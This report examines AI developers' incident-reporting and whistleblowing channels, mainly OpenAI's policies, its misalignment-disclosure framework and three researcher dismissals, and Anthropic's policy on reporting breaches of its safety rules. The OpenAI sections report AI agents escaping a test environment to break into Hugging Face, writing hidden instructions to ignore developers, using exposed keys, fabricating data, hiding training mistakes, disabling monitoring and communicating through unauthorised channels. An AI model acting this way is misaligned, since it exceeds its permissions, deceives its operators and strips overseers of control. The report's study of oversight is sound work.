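# Maintaining and independently auditing AI developers' incident-reporting and whistleblowing channels

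## What the channels are and how they can stop working

A reporting channel is any route by which a safety concern reaches someone with a duty to act on it, such as an email address, a hotline, a web form, a named officer or a government website. Companies that develop advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, run channels for reporting problems that have happened or are about to happen. Some developers opened theirs voluntarily. Since the start of 2026, a California law has also required certain AI companies to set up anonymous channels, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Keeping a channel working is harder than opening one because it takes staff, money and attention for years, and outsiders know very little about whether AI developers manage to do it.

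### Four kinds of channel

Whistleblowing channels serve staff and other insiders who suspect wrongdoing or danger. The company promises to protect reporters' identities and not to allow retaliation, which means harming them at work for speaking up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists AI safety concerns among the things staff can report, and invites reports even from staff who are unsure that what they saw counts as misconduct. Microsoft directs employees with concerns about its AI safety framework to its existing reporting channels, where they can choose to remain anonymous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for having a strong speak-up culture and quoted Microsoft's statement about these channels in support. That statement is a promise, though, and includes no figures on how many people have used the channels or how they fared.

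Engineers also need a way to flag what a model has done. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses the episode. Whoever first spots something like that in the logs needs to file an incident report, which is an account of something an AI system has already done or caused. The person need not be accusing anyone. Speed matters more than secrecy because the report has to reach someone who can stop the run.

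Outside researchers and users send flaw reports, which describe a weakness in an AI system whether or not it has caused harm. Developers accept these reports through public channels, which may cover only some kinds of flaw. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) contrasts Google's Vulnerability Reward Program, which offers rewards for vulnerabilities in its AI products, with OpenAI's Bug Bounty Program, which at that time covered the software around the models but not the models themselves. A new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) would therefore have fallen outside OpenAI's program. Because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on competitors' models, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want infrastructure that would send a flaw report to every party that may need to fix something.

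Government portals let people report without going through the company. The European Commission opened one at the end of November 2025 for people with a professional link to AI providers. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies in this group. They can report breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. Everyone else can use a separate complaints form, which requires a name and contact details. California's emergency services office takes confidential reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In September 2026, New York's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal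 conduct through her office's portal. Workers can do so anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* treats the request as a sign of closer scrutiny to come.

A portal depends on the law around it. The EU's tool opened months before protection against retaliation took effect in August 2026, so early users had encryption but little other protection, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out. A law can also block reporting requirements. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, a critic of the AI companies, says that a draft federal bill circulated by Anthropic would bar American states from requiring incident reports at all.

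### Why insiders matter

The public learns most of what it knows about a developer's practices from what the developer chooses to disclose. Outsiders can't tell from questioning a released model whether the company ran the tests it had promised before release. Employees know, but the law may give them little protection if they report it. Bommasani and colleagues observe that many existing whistleblower protections centre on violations of law, while a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

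Thirteen current and former employees made this complaint in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind; six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter appeared weeks after a public dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. It argued that confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

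They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away critics' vested pay. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would support open criticism, as long as trade secrets were protected. And it would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

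Under that last principle, the signatories accept that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, but should remain free to go to the public until then. The letter has no rule for who judges whether a process is adequate, or for what happens if an adequate one deteriorates, so an employee could be expected to report first through a channel that had stopped working unnoticed.

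OpenAI already had an anonymous integrity hotline, The Decoder reported, but the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted more. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders writes that the letter's principles should let people resolve concerns without having to trust the company alone to handle them. After leaving OpenAI, Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that September that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about very advanced AI on its own. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

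### One report, seven stages

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for a developer whose published safety policy requires a test, before every release, of whether the new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Three weeks before a model ships, she looks up its results and finds the previous model's numbers pasted in. Nobody ran the test on the new model, but no one has been harmed, and quite possibly no one has broken a law.

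Her report involves seven stages: finding the channel, sending the report, acknowledgement, triage, investigation, feedback, and what happens to her afterwards. In this example, all seven worked when the channel opened two years ago.

She starts with the company intranet. The policy was announced before she joined, and a reorganisation has since broken the link to it. This sort of failure is probably common. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, mention that earlier government whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because too few people had heard of them. According to JD Supra, American prosecutors who assess a company's compliance programme ask how the company publicises its hotline and whether anyone has used it. The right channel also depends on who is reporting. Under OpenAI's policy, a contractor should go to their own employer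 first unless the concern is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees.

Suppose she finds the page. Her company paid an outside vendor to run the hotline and the web form, but the contract lapsed in the spring when the manager who used to renew it changed jobs, and now nobody answers the hotline. The channel could also fail less noticeably. The form still loads, and the page still offers anonymity, which whoever wrote it meant sincerely, but the IT department has moved the form behind the company login, so every report now arrives with a username attached.

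An acknowledgement that arrives within seconds of submitting a form shows that the mail software is running, but not that anyone has opened the message. A shared inbox can go unread for months once the only person who checks it goes on leave. A reference number, such as the one the EU's complaints form generates, at least gives the sender something to quote when following up.

Triage is the initial decision about what a report concerns, how serious it is and who must handle it. The case handler who would have recognised a skipped weapons test as urgent has left. Her replacement, who comes from human resources, mistakes the report for a complaint about paperwork and files it behind a dispute over expenses. Release is three weeks away, so misfiling the report does as much damage as losing it. Beri and Baker recommend enough staff and money to sift tips properly, but they studied what attracts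 tips and did not measure how offices process them.

A subtler problem is who investigates the report. The policy assigns such reports to the head of safety, which made sense when the company wrote it. Since then she has also become responsible for releasing models on time, and nobody has updated the policy. The report about the skipped test now goes to an executive with a reason to dismiss it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests that internal auditors, who check a company's own controls, could receive such reports and take them to the board of directors. This would be a partial remedy, though the paper notes that it is not a typical job for internal auditors.

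Feedback means telling the reporter what came of her report, and often asking her for more information. If she reported anonymously, the investigators can reach her only through an inbox that she has to return to. Allwork.Space's *Corporate Whistleblowers Don't Report And Walk Away* (2026) describes a benchmark of 41,170 reports by SpeakUp, a company that sells reporting software, in which 45.8% of reporters logged back in to read the reply. SpeakUp presented this as good news, but with more than half not returning, a question such as "which model was it?" might well go unanswered. The figure is a vendor's own and covers workplaces in general, so it is a rough guide at best to what AI staff would do. The AI developer can also fail at this stage, if an overloaded handler closes cases without writing back.

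Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, in cases from 1978 to 2020, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation and between 43% and 57% saw their career prospects damaged. The ranges reflect gaps in the public record. The researchers drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so these rates may not hold for someone who quietly reports a problem and hears back in a week, but the notable cases are the ones other employees have heard about.

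Dismissing one employee can affect colleagues who have never filed a report. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger legal protection, don't claim to know which account is right, but they argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case and that the remaining staff see it as a warning anyway. OpenAI later parted with three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, and critics quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* were similarly alarmed.

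### What a test report can find

Much of what went wrong for the engineer was mechanical: a link was dead, a contract had lapsed, nobody read the inbox, and a handler had left. A company can find faults like these by having someone send a test report to check whether the channel receives, answers and routes it as promised. This reveals an unanswered phone line the same day. The tester should be independent of the managers who run the channel and of anyone who might be named in a report.

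Test reports are less effective at checking the later stages of handling a report. A tester who can see who opened the case might notice that it went to an executive with a conflict of interest. Testing the investigation itself is harder, because investigators have nothing to find when a report is invented, unless someone also plants evidence.

Test reports reveal almost nothing about whether people trust a channel. Trust fails when people stop believing that a report will lead to action, or that they will be safe after making one. Unlike an engineer at the company, the tester doesn't risk losing a job, a work visa or unvested shares, so a smooth reply to a test doesn't show what the engineer would dare to report. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40% to 80% of their cases, all of which involved people who reported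 anyway.

The two sorts of failure make each other worse. If an expired contract means an engineer hears nothing for two months, she will probably conclude that the company doesn't care, and may tell her team so. Renewing the contract takes a week, but it doesn't change what the team now believes.

### Why silence is hard to read

If a company's board receives a summary showing no safety reports in the past quarter, there may have been nothing to report. It may also be that staff had concerns but didn't trust the channel, found the form broken, or reported elsewhere. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report, though famous cases probably overstate this. A successful test report rules out a broken form but none of the other explanations.

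A rising count is also hard to interpret. Reports might double because twice as many tests were skipped, or because the number of skipped tests stayed the same and staff began to trust the channel. A manager who treats every increase as bad news gives people a reason to keep quiet.

Researchers also have little information about people who stay silent. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who reported successfully, because those who notice a problem and don't report it rarely leave a public trace. They tried to compensate by collecting what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent.

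### Audits, tests and monitoring

The three ways to check a channel differ mainly in how often the checks happen. In a one-off audit, someone reads the policy, interviews the staff who run the channel, perhaps sends a test report, and writes up the result. Periodic testing repeats these checks at set or random intervals. Continuous monitoring tracks measures such as the number of reports, the time taken to acknowledge them, and the share still open.

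American prosecutors already draw a similar distinction for corporate compliance in general. Under guidance the Justice Department revised in 2020, they ask whether a company's periodic review is limited to a "snapshot" in time or based on continuous access to operational data, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2020) explains.

The engineer's company shows why the timing matters. An audit in March finds everything in order, but the case handler leaves in June. A tester who sends a report every quarter would probably discover the vacancy by September, though a model would already have shipped in July. Monitoring could detect the vacancy within days, as reports start to take longer to be acknowledged, but only if somebody is sending reports. A channel that receives two a year produces almost no data to monitor, and the most serious safety concerns may well be that rare. In such a channel, test reports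 also give the monitoring something to measure.

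## OpenAI: a published policy, a misalignment process and three dismissals

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. It replaced that policy with a much longer one in January 2026, and in September it added a separate process for reporting models that misbehave. Two weeks later it fired three safety researchers. Outsiders can therefore compare written promises with events better at OpenAI than at any other developer, although OpenAI publishes no figures on how it handles reports made through its channels.

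### From exit agreements to a three-page policy

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the company, to keep equity they had already earned. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, to investigate. In July insiders warned that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. On 1 August the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the agreements.

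OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from the old ones. It made an exception where the promise was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and assesses companies' whistleblowing policies. In October, OpenAI published its policy for staff with concerns. It already had an anonymous reporting site, the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024. That was before the public dispute, so the dispute can't have prompted it.

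OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy under which staff could raise concerns with their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. OpenAI promised a fair and timely investigation of alleged misconduct, with some categories going to the board's Audit Committee. Objections to business or policy decisions, including research plans and product launches, went to the teams in charge of the subject. An employee who thought a launch was rushed, but not illegal, could therefore expect the people responsible for the launch to consider the complaint. The policy set no deadlines, and it mentioned feedback only for people who gave their names, and then case by case.

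Transformer pointed out that the legal team, which ran the channels, would also have to represent the company in any dispute that followed. Most staff worked at will, so OpenAI could dismiss them without showing cause, and a dismissal could cost them large future payouts. AIWI found seven priority problems in the policy, including a lack of performance indicators. It added in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that this was not evidence that OpenAI's system was weaker than its competitors', since none of them had published a policy.

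### The 2026 policy and its two tracks

Under OpenAI's revised 13-page policy of 12 January 2026, the compliance team now runs the Integrity Line. It tracks each concern, brings in subject experts and, where it can, tells the person who raised the concern the outcome. AI safety concerns have their own category, which covers any good-faith worry that OpenAI's models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks from its models), gaps in red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and poor monitoring.

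The new deadlines are the most concrete change. Compliance aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, then checks for conflicts of interest and passes the report to the right team. The reporter should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing some kinds of case, including those about harassment or retaliation, to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

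All of this appears under the heading of misconduct. For AI safety concerns, the policy sets no deadline for an acknowledgement or an update, and OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation. Compliance and the subject experts try to establish whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If they did, compliance can let the decision stand. It can also take the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The reporter is told when the review has finished.

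OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping the two apart. Safety disputes at a research company are often honest disagreements about evidence, and people might argue less freely if every objection counted as an accusation. But this doesn't explain the missing deadlines, because Compliance could acknowledge a safety concern within two days without investigating anybody.

The engineer who found last year's weapons-test results pasted into this year's file would have trouble working out which rules applied to her. If someone skipped the test on purpose, that is an intentional breach of safety policy, which OpenAI counts as misconduct, and deadlines apply. If someone forgot, it looks more like noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI lists as an AI safety concern and which carries no deadlines. She can't tell from the spreadsheet which happened. With release three weeks away,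 even the 30-day update could reach her after the model had shipped.

The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The main text of the 2026 policy drops that prohibition, and OpenAI instead tells staff that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This may well protect reporters better at first, since a technical barrier doesn't depend on anyone's restraint. But a change of site settings or supplier could make the statement false without anyone editing the policy. Staff could also work out a colleague's identity from the details of a report, without any metadata. An appendix for the European Union forbids disclosing a reporter's identity beyond authorised personnel without consent, except where the law requires it.

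### What AIWI found

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy with a group of whistleblowing scholars and lawyers and discussed its findings with OpenAI's leadership. In a preliminary assessment dated 27 January 2026, AIWI found that the new version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical: the stronger role for compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the deadlines. AIWI called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company.

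The "eight of 13" count treats partial fixes the same as full ones, so it isn't a grade. It also doesn't measure AIWI's influence, because OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the rewrite before the findings arrived. AIWI credits OpenAI with the two-day and 30-day deadlines without mentioning that they appear only under misconduct. That critical recommendation looks largely unmet for AI safety concerns, which AIWI cares about most.

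Most of the gaps AIWI listed concern who can enforce OpenAI's promises about the channel. AIWI couldn't tell how independent the compliance team is from the legal team, human resources and executives. It found no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome, and no binding language behind the promise not to retaliate. The text also lacked several commitments that match duties under SB 53, California's AI transparency law, though AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might meet them in practice.

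Above all, AIWI found no mention of monitoring, whether through performance indicators or regular reporting on the channel to the board, staff or public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the compliance team is meeting its two-day target for acknowledging reports. The team could measure this from a list of dates, and publishing a figure such as the share of reports acknowledged on time each quarter would let outsiders see if the channel was slowing down.

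AIWI based its assessment on the document alone and promised a fuller evaluation that OpenAI could comment on before publication. That promise was still on AIWI's page in June 2026, and no fuller evaluation appears to have followed. OpenAI still presented the January policy as current on its page in July.

In the meantime, AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate anything serious internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure can't show that reporting internally is more dangerous, because it doesn't account for how many whistleblowers report internally. If nine in ten do, they would make up about 90% of retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no more dangerous than reporting externally.

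### A process for misbehaving models

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different need, for a way to report misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI said the models also communicated through unauthorised channels during the break-in. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure had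 its limits.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Misalignment here means behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Staff had often waited to collect several cases into one report, or had put them in the safety documents that accompany a new model.

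Any employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should hear about it. They put the case on one of three tracks. If it needs little more work, it is "ready for disclosure", and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days. A case that needs a minor investigation gets 12 business days. Larger investigations, which usually involve third parties, have no fixed timetable.

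In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) don't say which event starts the time limit. If it starts when the team picks a track, a case could wait in a queue for a month before that and still count as on time. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it reserves the right to withhold details for security, legal or responsible-disclosure reasons.

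The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs more investigation. An employee who wants a case published and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This is a real addition, since AIWI had found no appeal of any kind in the January policy. But the appeal stays within management, and Fried and Sabin describe no role for the board or an outsider in deciding what to publish. An employee who suspected senior leadership of withholding an incident would therefore have to go back to the Integrity Line or to a government body.

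OpenAI published six reports on the first day. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into its summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers; OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys and then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Models had also used an internal software repository as a message board, passing requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

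By late October OpenAI had disclosed two more cases in which models disabled monitoring systems during a task, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This brought its disclosures to at least eight cases in about six weeks, though the first six were a backlog. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual incidents and don't show how often models misbehave. The reports also don't show how often staff flag cases, because OpenAI hasn't said how many flagged cases it decided not to publish.

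### How long disclosure has taken

The first reports included discovery dates, which appear in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Readers can use them to work out how long OpenAI knew about each case before the public did. The table lists some of these cases alongside the three incidents that drew the most criticism.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew | Gap |
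|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 21 July; full report on 26 August | 1 day; 37 days |
| Model writes instructions into its summaries | 9 August | 16 September | 38 days |
| Models hide mistakes during training | 9 July | 16 September | 69 days |
| Model uses an exposed key and invents figures | 25 May | 16 September | 114 days |
| Agents write to the German wiki | Weeks earlier, according to Koch | 4 September, from outside researchers | Weeks |
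| Incident involving an Australian Medicare site | Koch gives no date | By 23 September | Unknown |

The last two rows are based on *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Koch leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, so he is an interested party. He writes that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet until outside investigators found it. For the incident at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, he cites a *New York Times* report of 23 September but doesn't say when OpenAI learned of the incident. Altman replied to complaints about the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

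Koch is right about the order of events at Hugging Face, but the dates suggest slow detection more than slow disclosure. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with the attack on 20 July and went public on 21 July. A reporting channel for staff could not have sped this up much unless somebody had spotted the agents sooner. OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports with the full findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

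The cases with long gaps are more worrying for a reporting channel, because somebody at OpenAI already knew. The most recent took 38 days, against a target of six or 12 business days for anything but a large investigation. None of these cases broke the new deadlines, which didn't exist yet, but they give a baseline that anyone can compare with the gaps for cases OpenAI discovers after 16 September.

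That comparison will leave out the worst cases. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the large-investigation track. An incident that harms another company may take longer to investigate, and the victim may need time to repair its systems before anyone publishes the details. Even so, the framework commits OpenAI to dates only for its smaller failures, although the Hugging Face incident is what made the framework necessary.

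### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* report from later that month, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The background is a disagreement about how visible a model's reasoning should stay. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Over the summer, staff at several companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal with others inside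 OpenAI and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak, meanwhile, was working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the encrypted app Signal in chats with Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

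The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says the company told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, he replied, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He says he was authorised to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

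Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that the IT team never acted on her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately, according to Financial Express.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says there was a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It called its former employees' willingness to challenge ideas valuable and said critical debates about safety happen there every day. It has not described the violations because, it says, it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the *Journal*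 that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Both sides agree that OpenAI fired all three after a leak inquiry, that Korbak had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that the researchers had argued openly inside the company for keeping models' reasoning readable. They disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information and why OpenAI fired them. The public evidence can't settle either question. Neither side can cite messages that have disappeared, and OpenAI's silence is consistent both with protecting its former employees' privacy and with having a weak case.

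OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns first through ordinary discussion, as Balesni describes doing, and promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It also promises to protect people who report to an outside authority, but defines that as a regulator, a legislature or another government body, which excludes METR. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unauthorised communication channels as examples of misconduct. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator therefore has to know exactly what to share and over which app, but the policy gives no guidance on either.

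OpenAI says its rules on sensitive information are clear, but the researchers wrote that the company was still developing its procedures during an unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak believed he was acting within them. The written rules on contact with METR that applied in August would do much to show who is right, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing anyone's employment.

### After the dismissals

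On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. The committee is also the highest body to which compliance can take a safety concern under the January policy. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its models, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly a day later, agreeing that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and saying they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

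Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. So the dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with METR, which Korbak had feared might happen, but they may have changed what OpenAI's staff are willing to tell METR.

The three have not settled on one explanation. According to The Hans India, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned that month and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture. He mainly complained that AI companies don't hire people with experience of running dangerous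 systems safely, so his departure is little evidence of whether the Integrity Line works.

### Whether the dismissals deterred anyone

Colleagues may have taken the dismissals as a warning even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for them, but the evidence for this is thin. Korbak told the *Journal* that he was hearing from colleagues who were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to hear such things, but he has an obvious interest in the story, and it is unclear how many colleagues he meant. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, but it has an equal interest in the story and also gave no numbers.

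Fear could also affect each reporting route differently. Staff who no longer dare to message an evaluator might still speak up in a meeting, and those who stop speaking up in meetings might turn to the Integrity Line because it is anonymous. Anonymous reports would then rise as trust fell, so comparing the number of reports before and after 1 October would prove little. It would help to know how many reports concerned AI safety and what share of them were anonymous, and to survey staff anonymously about whether they would report a serious concern and by which route.

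The survey would need an earlier round to compare with, and even September 2026 would be an imperfect baseline. OpenAI had already fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed, and the senior safety executive in January 2026. Anyone those cases had scared out of raising concerns was already silent. But some of the data should exist, because the compliance team's job includes tracking each concern. OpenAI could probably compare its reports from before and after the dismissals this week.

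## Anthropic: a channel for reporting breaches of its own safety policy

Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its Claude models. The channel is narrower than OpenAI's because it covers breaches of one policy rather than misconduct in general. But Anthropic has promised to check that the channel works, a commitment AIWI couldn't find in OpenAI's policy. The promise is short, and outsiders can see almost nothing of how Anthropic carries it out.

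### From two pages to a published policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In 2024 it announced that employees could anonymously report concerns about its compliance with the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying it out. It didn't publish the rules for reporting. An employee said publicly that year that they were two pages long and linked to an outside company's reporting site. People could open the site from a personal device, or after leaving Anthropic, and it gave them a random password so they could log back in and exchange messages without giving a name.

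While writing this description, the employee tried out the channel. They had forgotten the name of the internal shortcut, so they searched a list of links for it and added some easier names, which fixed a small problem with finding the channel. They then clicked through to the text box but submitted nothing. This is the closest thing to a public test of the channel. It showed that the site was up, but not whether anyone would have read a report.

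Reports went by default to Sam McCandlish, then the RSO. Someone who didn't trust him could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Her brother Dario is the chief executive, so a complaint to the board about him would have gone to her. When people pointed this out, the employee offered to suggest another board member as an alternative contact.

Anthropic published its policy on reporting RSP breaches in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports still went to the RSO, by then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the RSO's behaviour went to the president. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, a supplier of reporting hotlines. Anthropic released a revised policy to its staff in February 2026 but didn't post it publicly until 24 March. For at least three weeks, anyone checking the channel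 against the public text would have used an outdated version.

### What changed in February 2026

The table sets the December text, as AIWI described it, beside the revised policy and the RSP commitments that go with it.

| Clause | December 2025 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Suspected breaches of the RSP | The same, but under a rewritten RSP |
| Usual recipient | The RSO | The RSO or another recipient, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO |
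| Report about the RSO | Goes to the president | At least one recipient must sit on the board |
| Anonymity | Through an outside hotline | Through an outside hotline; staff can also use email |
| Informal questions | No separate route | Allowed, but they don't start an investigation |
| Checks on the channel | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews | Periodic hotline tests by the team that runs it, with internal and external reviews |

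The most useful change is that staff can now choose who receives a report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the RSO approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports that Anthropic has broken it. Almost any serious report about a release is therefore partly about a decision the RSO approved. Staff can send such a report elsewhere without first accusing the RSO of anything.

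The board-member rule doesn't require the board member to be independent of management, so the president could still receive the reports as long as she sits on the board.

### What happens to a report

Staff can report by email or through the third-party hotline, with or without giving their names. A case manager handles the report, and the reporter can ask for it to bypass the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to take corrective action if it finds a breach, and to document the report and the investigation's findings. It also promises to protect reporters from retaliation.

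Anthropic doesn't define "promptly", so the engineer who found the copied weapons-test results could get an answer the next day or only after the model has shipped. OpenAI sets deadlines for misconduct reports, but it doesn't formally investigate AI safety concerns, whereas Anthropic promises to investigate every report of a possible RSP breach.

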